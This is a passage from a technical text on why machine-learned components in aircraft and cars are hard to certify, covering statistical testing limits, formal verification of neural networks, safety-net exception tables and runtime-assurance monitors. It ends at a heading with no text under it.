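The runway-finding network from the previous section can process ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If any wrong answer could destroy the aircraft and errors were independent, its budget for each image would be:

10⁻⁹ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴

A test to support that figure would need about a hundred trillion images, all with correct answers. Errors on successive images are also not independent. The camera sees nearly the same scene a tenth of a second later, so a network that misses the runway in one image will probably miss it in the next. As a result, 10,000 images from a single approach are much closer to one independent observation than to 10,000.

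Dependence also weakens a common safeguard, which is to require several detections before acting. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an example in which a network looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew:

1. The safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign in no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.
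2. The network examines 12 images in the time available. Ordinary software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them.
3. If misses were independent, the component would stay within its limit as long as the network missed no more than 12.4% of images.
4. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. The component would then miss a sign in about 5 in 100,000 operations.

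A network that is wrong one time in ten thus becomes a component that is wrong one time in 20,000, provided that its errors in different images are independent. If glare or dirt made the network miss a particular sign in either all 12 images or none, the component would miss one sign in ten. That is 500 times the limit, even though the network met its requirement exactly. Pai accepts that the images are not independent. He uses the assumption to set the requirements but warns engineers not to rely on it when they verify them.

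Engineers can avoid the problem by counting whole encounters with a sign instead of images. By the same rule of three, 15,000 independent encounters without a missed sign would support a miss rate of no more than 2 in 10,000. Collecting that many would take a lot of taxiing, but it is possible. That number is enough only because the failure is classed as minor and the pilots also look for signs themselves.

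General-purpose AI models can show a similar gap between average and dependable performance. A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong when someone asks again or changes the wording slightly.

### A bound on the average error

Developers often report a network's error rate on a test set, but the rate on all the images it could meet may be higher. A generalisation bound limits the difference. One of the simplest, which Pai uses, comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

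P(|true error rate − measured error rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of independent test images and ε is the tolerance. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln 40 ÷ (2ε²) ≈ 1.84 ÷ ε²

Suppose the runway network may be wrong on at most 2% of images, and it gets 1% wrong in the test. The tolerance is the difference, 0.01, so about 18,000 images are enough. Pai wants a tolerance of 0.012 but accepts only a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong, so he needs 26,393 images.

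The sample size rises with the square of the precision, so this bound becomes hopeless at very low error rates. An error-free test is more efficient there, though few image networks could pass one:

| Tolerance, or error rate to support | Images needed for the Hoeffding bound | Images needed if the network makes no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1.8 million | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 180 million | 30,000 |
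| 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | About 2 × 10²⁷ | About 10¹⁴ |

The bound holds only if developers keep the test images out of training. Comparing several candidate networks on the same test images can also invalidate it, as Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean. The more candidates the developers try, the more likely it is that the one that scores best was just lucky on those images.

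Using the training images instead is possible in theory, but the developers then have to allow for every network that training could have produced. With M possible networks, the formula becomes:

n ≥ ln(40M) ÷ (2ε²)

A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. For the same 1% tolerance, this simple method would require about 110 billion images instead of 18,000. More refined methods need fewer images, but using a separate test set is usually much easier.

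### Conditions that the average hides

A generalisation bound applies only to the average error over all inputs, and it holds only if the test images come from the same mix of conditions as the images the component receives in service. Both restrictions matter for a critical function, although they matter little for an application that sorts holiday photographs.

If the runway network always failed in wet snow at dusk, and one landing in 10,000 took place in those conditions, the fault would add only 0.01 percentage points to the average error. A test set of 18,000 images would contain about two images of wet snow at dusk, and their errors would be hard to notice among the 180 or so that the developers already accept. But the network would fail once in every 10,000 landings, which is 100,000 times the catastrophic limit if each flight lasts an hour.

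If an airline moves the aircraft to a northern route where one winter landing in ten is in wet snow at dusk, the network's error rate rises from 1% to about 11%. The bound is still mathematically valid, but it applies to a mix of weather that the aircraft no longer flies in. Cima and colleagues therefore say that any performance guarantee requires the inputs to fit the distribution identified during development. Pai adds that a failure probability is constant only while that distribution is stable.

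Developers can reduce the problem by testing each condition separately. The earlier example of input distribution coverage had 1,125 pairs of feature values. To support an error rate of 0.1% for every pair, developers would need at most 3.4 million images if the component made no errors, and fewer if each image counted towards several pairs. This is practical for a large company. It also gives much better evidence than one overall average, but only about conditions that somebody listed, and it can miss a failure that occurs only when three features are combined.

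EASA uses generalisation bounds in its safety guidance with these limits in mind. It does not quantify the reliability of conventional software, but it asks applicants to estimate the reliability of a learned component when the safety assessment is quantitative. Applicants measure the error, add a margin for the generalisation gap, and convert the result into a probability for each way the component can fail. EASA cautions that such errors are averages. It also acknowledges that connecting probability in machine learning with probability in safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

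Applicants must therefore also look for parts of the operational design domain where the error is unusually high and deal with them separately, for example by restricting use or changing the architecture. If the margin is too large to be useful, they can constrain the training to get a tighter bound. EASA expected to refine this method through MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme.

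Testing is more practical at Level C, the highest level that EASA would accept at first. For a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour, a hundred aircraft could fly the necessary 300,000 failure-free hours in a year.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, are more optimistic about statistics. They propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and that a statistical tool, RoMA, then certify whether a network meets it. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's confidence score for the leading wrong answer each time. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the tail of the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. On small collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes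 instead of hours.

This result is useful for random disturbances around known inputs. It does not extend to failure rates of one in a billion, because a curve that fits the observed scores well may still be badly wrong in the far tail. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to software reliability models, which experiments can confirm only at failure rates high enough to observe. Levy and Perl accept that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution. They also cite the 10⁻⁹ target for flight control as proof that numerical thresholds are verifiable in complex systems, but nobody verifies that number for the software.

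### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the largest public test of learned components in a dangerous task. *Certified Control* (2021) puts the fatality rate of human drivers at about one per 100 million miles and the distance needed to show a lower rate, with 95% confidence, at 275 million miles. This is the rule of three again, and it assumes that the cars kill nobody on the way. Waymo, the robotaxi company, claimed about 20 million miles at the time. Fleets have driven much further since then, and the same calculation gives the most that any total could support:

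| Miles without a death | Fatality rate supported, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 15 |
| 100 million | 3 |
| 275 million | 1.1 |
| 1 billion | 0.3 |

A company can get strong evidence from its fleet that its cars cause fewer minor collisions long before it has strong evidence about deaths, because minor collisions are more common. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once in a million miles, 3 million miles without one is enough to support a lower rate for the fleet. However, a car could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions and still fail in some rare, lethal situation.

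This level of proof also falls far short of the figures in the safety standards. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 275 million miles takes 11 million hours, which supports a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A fleet would need to drive 7.5 billion miles without the event in question to support 10⁻⁸, and 75 billion to support 10⁻⁹.

All these miles are evidence about the complete car on the roads where it operates. If the camera network misses a pedestrian but the radar detects them, no crash occurs and the mileage record does not show the network's failure. So a supplier cannot move the network to another car and claim the same record.

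Companies could examine the network's own errors, but these are harder to count. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on how they model the other road users.

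The records may also lack detail. Salako and Muhammad give an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions that includes two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. An assessor who knows only that there were four failures has to allow for uncertainty about which kind each was. Salako and Muhammad find that even cautious attempts to do this can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Did Level A software ever pass such a test?

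No one tests conventional Level A software for 3 billion hours before certification either, so a developer of the runway network could reasonably ask why the network should have to pass such a test.

Littlewood and Strigini made a similar complaint about conventional programs in 1993. The avionics software standard of the time set no numerical target for software errors because no available method gave trustworthy results. They took it to mean that a very low failure probability was necessary but that, since nobody could prove it, the authorities would accept other, weaker evidence. By 2011, some people were citing their arguments to defend the standard, on the grounds that it is useless to require a test nobody can carry out. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed and still wanted a reason to believe that good practice leads to few enough failures. Industrial standards had not settled the matter.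 *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top level, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

The best available reply came from Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. Reviews, traceability and coverage are poor evidence that a program fails at some tiny rate. They are better evidence that it contains no dangerous faults at all, in which case it will never fail dangerously. Let p be the probability that the program is free of such faults, and q the chance that a faulty program fails on any one flight. The probability of surviving n flights is:

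p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as the number of flights grows. If assessors are 99% sure that the program has no dangerous faults, it has at least a 99% chance of running without a dangerous failure for the life of the entire fleet, however many flights that involves. Testing alone could not support this claim.

Service experience can then protect against the possibility that the assessors were wrong. Rushby and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the few beliefs that assessors can justify and calculates the worst case consistent with them. If assessors are 90% sure that a program is fault-free and know nothing about q, then after 1,000 safe flights the program has at least a 97% chance of completing another 1,000 safely, and at least a 93% chance of completing 10,000 more. With a prior confidence of 50%, the minimum chance of completing another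 1,000 drops to 83%, and with no prior confidence there is no guaranteed minimum.

This fits the way airliners enter service. Flight tests might total about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million by 2014. The test flights cannot justify confidence in all 62 million, but they only have to justify the first six months of service with a few aircraft. The flights in those months then help justify the next six months with more aircraft. Salako and Muhammad describe similar work on autonomous vehicles, in which a company expands its fleet in stages as the evidence grows.

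This argument does little for the runway network, because its developers already know that it gets some images wrong. An assessor could still claim that none of the errors is dangerous, for example because they never last long enough to affect the landing, but would need evidence for that claim. For the ground spoilers, the evidence was a complete requirement and a program simple enough for reviewers to read. A large image network has neither, so p is close to zero and the assessor still needs the 3 billion hours.

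Service history is also harder to reuse. Engineers like to change a trusted design in small steps so that most of the old evidence still applies, but retraining can alter a network's behaviour anywhere. Old evidence is also harder to apply when the environment changes, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor starts out 80% confident in a vehicle. Seeing 200 failure-free scenarios in a new environment raises that confidence to 84.4%, and adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment raises it to about 90%. Further evidence from the old environment makes little difference, because the assessor's initial assumptions limit how high the confidence can go.

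The argument for Level A has a gap of its own, which is that nobody has measured p. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a flaw those objectives should have excluded. They also suggested counting how many such programs have served for years without that kind of failure. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives an idea of the numbers involved. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is:

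(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Reaching 99% would take 98 successful projects in a row, and the projects would have to be alike. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone can say how similar an automatic landing system is to a fly-by-wire system. The record is also imperfect, since the software on Qantas Flight 72 had gone through the top-level process and still contained a dangerous flaw. Levy and Perl cite a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. That claim is encouraging, but it leaves out non-fatal accidents and may leave out programs that correctly carried out a bad requirement.

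Conventional software therefore has a better case than a large network, though not a proven one. John Rushby and the safety specialist Robin Bloomfield have since tried to make such cases more rigorous with a method called Assurance 2.0. Developers write an argument in which, as far as possible, each step follows logically from the evidence below it. They then search for "defeaters", reasons a step might be wrong, and stop when they can find no credible doubt that would change the conclusion. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

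Bloomfield and Rushby's method can also produce probabilities. However, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that they attach little significance to the absolute values for high-level claims and recommend using them only for comparisons. The method could thus help an assessor decide which of two arguments for the runway network is stronger, but it could not establish a failure probability of one in a billion from either.

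Prior confidence could instead come from another part of the system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies conservative Bayesian inference to road tests of autonomous vehicles, suggests that safety monitors with simple jobs, such as stopping the vehicle, could perhaps be built without machine learning. Developers could then verify the monitors by conventional methods and combine that evidence with the road test results.

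### Comparing the machine with a person

Another proposal is to require only that a learned component do better than the person it replaces. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini accepted this reasoning for some applications. Their example was robotic surgery, where people make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

For driving, the change makes the claim testable. One death per 100 million miles is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so a large fleet can collect enough evidence in a few years. Banning driverless cars until they are much safer than human drivers could also lead to more deaths, if the cars were already safer than the drivers they would have replaced.

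The comparison is less helpful in an airliner. Nobody has good figures for how often pilots misjudge the position of a runway, and on many approaches the runway network would have to be compared with radio guidance and conventional software as well as with a pilot's eyes. EASA asks that the risk from an AI-based system be no higher than that from an equivalent traditional system, so the existing probability targets still apply. Even "no worse than before" can be ambiguous. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a new alarm that might miss fewer dangers but give more false warnings, in which case its effect on safety would depend on how the operators respond.

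An average can also hide failures that cluster together. Pilots vary, so if one misreads a runway in wet snow, the next may read it correctly, but every aircraft with the same network would make the same mistake in the same conditions. A fleet could match the human accident rate over ten years and still have several of its accidents in one week of bad winter weather.

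## Can mathematical proof show that a learned component is safe?

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, whereas a test covers only one. If engineers could prove that the runway-finding network's error stays within five pixels on every image it might receive, they would not need 3 billion hours of flying to support the claim. DO-333 already lets proofs replace some reviews and tests of conventional aviation software. For the network, the difficulty is specifying which images it might receive and the right answer for each.

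### A network with two neurons

To verify a network, engineers choose a region of inputs and a property the output should have throughout that region. A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the property. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

An example network has one input, x, an aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline, which lies between −1 and 1. Each of its two neurons uses the rule described earlier, passing on its total, or zero if the total is negative. Engineers call this rule a ReLU (rectified linear unit).

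a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

The goal is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method calculates the range of each value in the network from the ranges of its inputs. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, this range doesn't prove that y stays within the limit, but it doesn't reveal a fault either.

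The interval is too wide because the method has forgotten that both neurons receive the same x. For y to reach 2, a would have to be 1, which needs x = 1, while b would also have to be 1, which needs x = −1. Splitting the problem at zero removes the impossible combination:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then a = x and b = 0, so y is between 0 and 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y is again between 0 and 1.

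The two cases cover every input, and y stays below 1.5 in both, so the property holds.

A better kind of bound can avoid the split. Over this range, max(0, x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1) ÷ 2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x) ÷ 2. Adding the two lines gives:

y ≤ (x + 1) ÷ 2 + (1 − x) ÷ 2 = 1

The x cancels because this method tracks where each value came from. In a large network, the lines leave a little slack at every neuron, and the slack accumulates, so the best verifiers combine lines with splitting.

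Splitting can produce too many cases to check. Each neuron may be on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying networks of this type is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, or whether such a method exists.

### Collision avoidance, 2017

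The verifier Reluplex made proofs about neural networks look practical. Katz and colleagues tried it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had been using a table of more than 2 GB to turn measurements into advice, and its designers worried that certified avionics hardware would not have enough memory for it. They replaced the table with 45 small networks that fitted into less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

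Earlier work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted statements about all encounters of a given kind, and wrote ten of them. These are some of the results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" scores within a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 |
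| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two variants) | 42 each | All proved | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| With an intruder near and approaching from the left, it advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, it never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the last advice, it repeats that or gives "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

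Reluplex avoided checking most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons by splitting a neuron into those two cases only when other repairs had failed five times. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

On 35 networks, the verifier found violations of a property requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and slow. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the property. A proof that a network satisfies a property helps show that it is safe only if the property is right, much as the avionics software on Flight 72 was only as good as its requirements.

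### What verifiers can prove now

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at the VNN-COMP competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the 116-second limit for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 questions on the list. Hardware has improved since 2017, but most of the gain probably comes from better methods.

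The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and does most of the work on a graphics processor. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Its results on individual benchmarks varied a good deal:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
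| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Larger photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of only +1 and −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The people who set the photograph and transformer questions removed many easy ones, so these scores are not typical success rates. But they show that size is no longer the obvious barrier. Levy and Perl consider exact verification intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, and VGG-16 is far larger. The vision transformers have around two thousand times fewer parameters than VGG-16, but were harder to verify because their arithmetic is more complicated.

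The more important limit is what the tools proved, which for nearly all the image questions was local robustness. The verifier takes one picture that the network classifies correctly and proves that the answer stays the same if the pixels change by no more than a small amount, often one or two steps on a 256-level brightness scale. For the runway network, such a proof would rule out errors caused by the carefully aligned brightness changes that random testing misses. However, it would cover only pictures nearly identical to the original, and rain on the lens or a different airport would change the picture far more than that.

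In one benchmark, the task is to determine whether an indoor-robot network still recognises an object when the camera moves by tiny amounts, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or back. α,β-CROWN reached a result in 99 of the 100 cases and proved the property in 93. With proofs of that range, covering one metre of movement in a single direction would take 50,000 proofs for each scene. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second would cross the range of one proof in less than a third of a microsecond.

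Developers can also train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this lowers its accuracy. One network that Ladner and colleagues describe sorts small photographs into ten classes. It gets 83.5% of them right, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to changes of about two brightness steps for 66.0%. For changes of about eight steps, a network of the same design gets 57.2% right, with proofs for 35.5%. In these cases, a third or more of the test pictures had a wrong answer or no proof. A Level A function could not use a guarantee with so many exceptions unless something else dealt with them.

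### Wrong proofs and rounded numbers

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One, Agate, did so 955 times, largely because of a last-minute error in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN had one penalty, on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples designed to catch unsound tools.

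A false proof is harder to detect than a false alarm, which anyone can check by running the network on the claimed counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties, when no other tool managed more than 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had already removed pictures with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have done very well, or some of its proofs may be wrong.

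The remedy is to make the verifier produce a proof that a simpler program can check. In the two-neuron example, suppose that y could be 1.5 or more. Adding the two straight-line bounds gives y ≤ 1, so 1.5 ≤ 1, which is false. A checker needs only those bounds and some addition to confirm this. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker for the proofs of Marabou, another verifier. It uses Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that contradictory linear inequalities can be combined to give a false statement like this one. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, but its organisers name them as a longer-term goal.

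Rounding causes a further problem, because most verifiers model networks in real arithmetic, while computers store only a limited number of digits. For example, a network that adds 1,000 to its input, applies a ReLU and then subtracts 1,000 returns any positive input unchanged in real arithmetic, so a verifier can prove that an input of 0.1 or more always gives a positive output. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, so the output is zero and the installed network violates the property, even though the proof is correct for real arithmetic.

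The verifier's arithmetic may also be inexact. Katz and colleagues used rounded numbers in Reluplex for speed and monitored the accumulated error, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee sound results. In 2026 the competition's organisers tightened their rules so that a claimed counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if it exactly violates the property when they run the network in a fixed software environment. They accept that another environment may give a different verdict when outputs are very close to a limit.

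Engineers can deal with this in two ways. They can prove a slightly stricter property and show separately that rounding error cannot exceed the difference. The margin that Valot and colleagues proposed for comparing trained and installed networks would suit this approach, though their measurements covered only test inputs. Alternatively, engineers can verify the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this and supplies 912 pieces of C code with known verdicts, from single neurons to complete networks, for testing verification tools.

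### Safety nets

The best case for proof in aviation comes from going back to the table that the ACAS Xu networks replaced. The table gives the correct advice for every combination of inputs on a grid, so it is a complete specification, which is exactly what the runway network lacks. The ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote describe only parts of it. A safety net checks all of it:

1. Engineers train a network to reproduce the table, using every entry. They keep no entries back for testing, because the network will never have to deal with a grid point it has not seen. Overfitting, which ruins most networks, does no harm here.
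2. They run the trained network on every grid point and compare its advice with the table's.
3. They store each point where the network is wrong in a second, smaller table, together with the correct advice.
4. In flight, the system looks in the small table first. If the current situation is there, it uses the stored advice, and otherwise it asks the network.

Together, the network and the table of exceptions then match the original table at every grid point. A poor network would be just as safe as a good one, but it would need a larger table of exceptions. This approach doesn't require estimating a failure rate on unseen inputs, so the statistical problems of the previous section do not arise.

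Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built two such systems at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They used HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of horizontal and vertical collision avoidance:

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
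| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both would fit in a current flight management computer with 512 MB of memory. On a workstation, each answer took less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and the system needs only one per second.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need. This comparison favors the safety nets, because HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations than ACAS X. The 40 HCAS networks have about 2.2 million grid points in total, and the nine VCAS networks have about 36.5 million. An ordinary array that stores the number of the correct advice in one byte per point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Each array would be smaller than the corresponding safety net and equally correct. A more compact format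 for the exceptions could shrink the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, which is smaller than its array, but the HCAS networks alone are already larger than the HCAS array.

The experiment is therefore better evidence for the guarantee than for the saving in memory. Compression would matter more for the complete ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues estimate has about 1.2 billion grid points per network. Nobody has yet shown how many exceptions a network would leave at that size, and Christensen and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the number.

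The guarantee also applies only at the grid points, while real aircraft fly between them. HCAS has 41 values for the bearing of the other aircraft, an average of one every nine degrees, and assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point before it consults the table or the network, so the network never receives an input that the engineers have not checked. But they still have to show that advice computed for an intruder at nine degrees is safe for one at five degrees. The original tables handled such cases by interpolating between neighbouring scores, which these safety nets cannot do because they keep only the best advice, not the scores.

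An earlier, Airbus-led design covered the space between grid points. According to Christensen and colleagues, Damour and colleagues (2021) divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes and used verifiers to check the network's advice throughout each box. Boxes that the verifiers could not confirm went into the exception table. The two best versions agreed with the original table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. Their networks took up about 122 MB and 218 MB, and their exception tables took up 162 kB and 39 kB. The proofs applied only to one pair of speeds and to encounters with no time left before the closest approach. DLR's method covers every time step on its grid but gives no guarantee between grid points.

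DLR's exhaustive check also avoids the floating-point problem that affects conventional proofs, because it runs the real network with real rounding. This holds only if engineers repeat the check on the flight computer.

### Why cameras are different

A safety net for the runway network would need a table of pictures with the correct corner positions for each. Even a colour picture of 52 by 52 pixels, the size used in one VNN-COMP benchmark, has 8,112 brightness values, which allow about 10¹⁹⁵³⁵ different pictures, too many for any computer to go through. Engineers also have no way to calculate the correct entries. For collision avoidance, they calculated the right advice from a model of how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be. They have no comparable formula that takes pixels and returns the true corners of a runway, and if they did, they could use it instead of the network.

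The lack of a specification also weakens the proofs that verifiers can give. A proof of local robustness takes the correct answer from the label a person gave one picture, and assumes that the same answer holds for all nearby pictures. If the label marks a taxiway by mistake, the verifier can prove that the network marks the taxiway in all of them. EASA (2026) noted more generally, in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully by working down from requirements.

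Partial specifications are still worth proving. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) counts more than a dozen verifiers that support VNN-LIB, a formal language for stating properties. The first version of VNN-LIB could describe only one run of one network. The second version, released in 2026, allows a property to compare several runs, so engineers can now state the rule that shifting the picture by ten pixels should shift the corners by ten pixels. Proving this rule near a given picture may be feasible, but proving it for all pictures would be a much larger problem.

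A more ambitious approach replaces the camera with a model of it. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Its designers attached a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The combined system has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and the correct steering can be determined from the position and heading. Nine of the 13 tools resolved all 60 properties, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other.

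This turns a perception problem into one much like ACAS Xu, and it is the most promising idea so far for cameras. But the proof covers only the images that the second network can generate. That network also learned from data, and it represents all weather, lighting and dirt with two numbers. If it never generates tyre rubber on the touchdown zone, the proof does not cover runways with rubber there. Engineers would have to show that the generated images include everything a real camera could see, which would again require collecting real images.

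### Ordinary code that an AI wrote

The tool Vibecheck came second in VNN-COMP 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It answered 3,108 questions, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties for wrong answers.

Vibecheck is ordinary source code, not a learned component, although a learned system wrote most of it. Its behaviour follows from statements that a person can read. If an AI wrote the ground-spoiler software, engineers could trace the expression "(A and B) or C" to its requirement, measure MC/DC, examine the object code and prove properties under DO-333, as they would for a human programmer's work. The difficulties with weights and training data would arise only if the program contained a trained network, and then only for that network.

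The AI is then a development tool, and the qualification it needs depends on how much people rely on its output. EASA's September 2026 paper proposes a risk-based filter for AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is close to the existing rule for code generators, which requires the top qualification level only for generators whose output nobody checks.

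So a company could let an AI write the spoiler software, probably without qualifying the AI, if the company carried out the full Level A verification itself. If the AI also replaced the engineers who review the code, the company would have to qualify it for that job, which would be very hard because a large language model is itself a network with no complete specification. In principle, an applicant who wanted credit for Vibecheck's proofs would likewise need to qualify Vibecheck or have a separate program check each proof.

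Checks may not be independent even when people review the results. If one AI writes both the code and the tests from the same ambiguous requirement, it may misread the requirement the same way twice, and the tests will pass. Human teams can make the same mistake, which is one reason Level A requires a different person or tool to check so much of the work.

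## Can a simpler system guard a learned component in a critical function?

Neither testing nor proof can bring the runway-finding network to Level A, so designers may instead try to design an aircraft that survives the network's mistakes. A second, simpler system monitors the aircraft and takes over before a mistake becomes dangerous. Programmers can write this guard conventionally, from requirements, and most of the Level A or ASIL D requirements then apply to the guard instead of the network.

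### How the takeover works

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, separate the job of keeping the vehicle safe from everything else the controller has to do:

1. The learned component, or primary controller, proposes a command, such as a turn.
2. A monitor calculates whether the command would keep the vehicle inside a safe envelope, meaning the set of situations from which a fallback could still prevent an accident.
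3. If it would, the command passes through unchanged.
4. If it would not, a switch gives control to the fallback, a simpler controller that engineers have already verified.
5. The primary controller gets control back once the vehicle is safely inside the envelope again, or the fallback completes the trip.

A design with a hard switch of this kind is a Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. Other designs adjust the proposed command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe.

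Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the envelope with a car heading for a wall. A car that has not yet hit the wall may already be going too fast to stop, so the monitor has to look ahead. With speed v, braking deceleration a and distance d, the car is inside the envelope only if:

v² ÷ (2a) ≤ d

At 100 metres from the wall, with brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the limit is about 32 metres per second. If the monitor and brakes need half a second to react, the limit falls to about 29 metres per second.

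This formula does not depend on the primary controller. If the brakes work as assumed and the measured distance is right, the car will stop in time even if the controller's commands were random. Engineers can therefore retrain a neural network controller without verifying the guard again, which removes one of the worst problems with learned components.

An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to end in something it can keep doing, such as flying a circle in clear airspace. When the envelope is too complicated to calculate in advance, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the current position and switch to it when the simulation shows almost no room left for it.

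### Automatic ground collision avoidance

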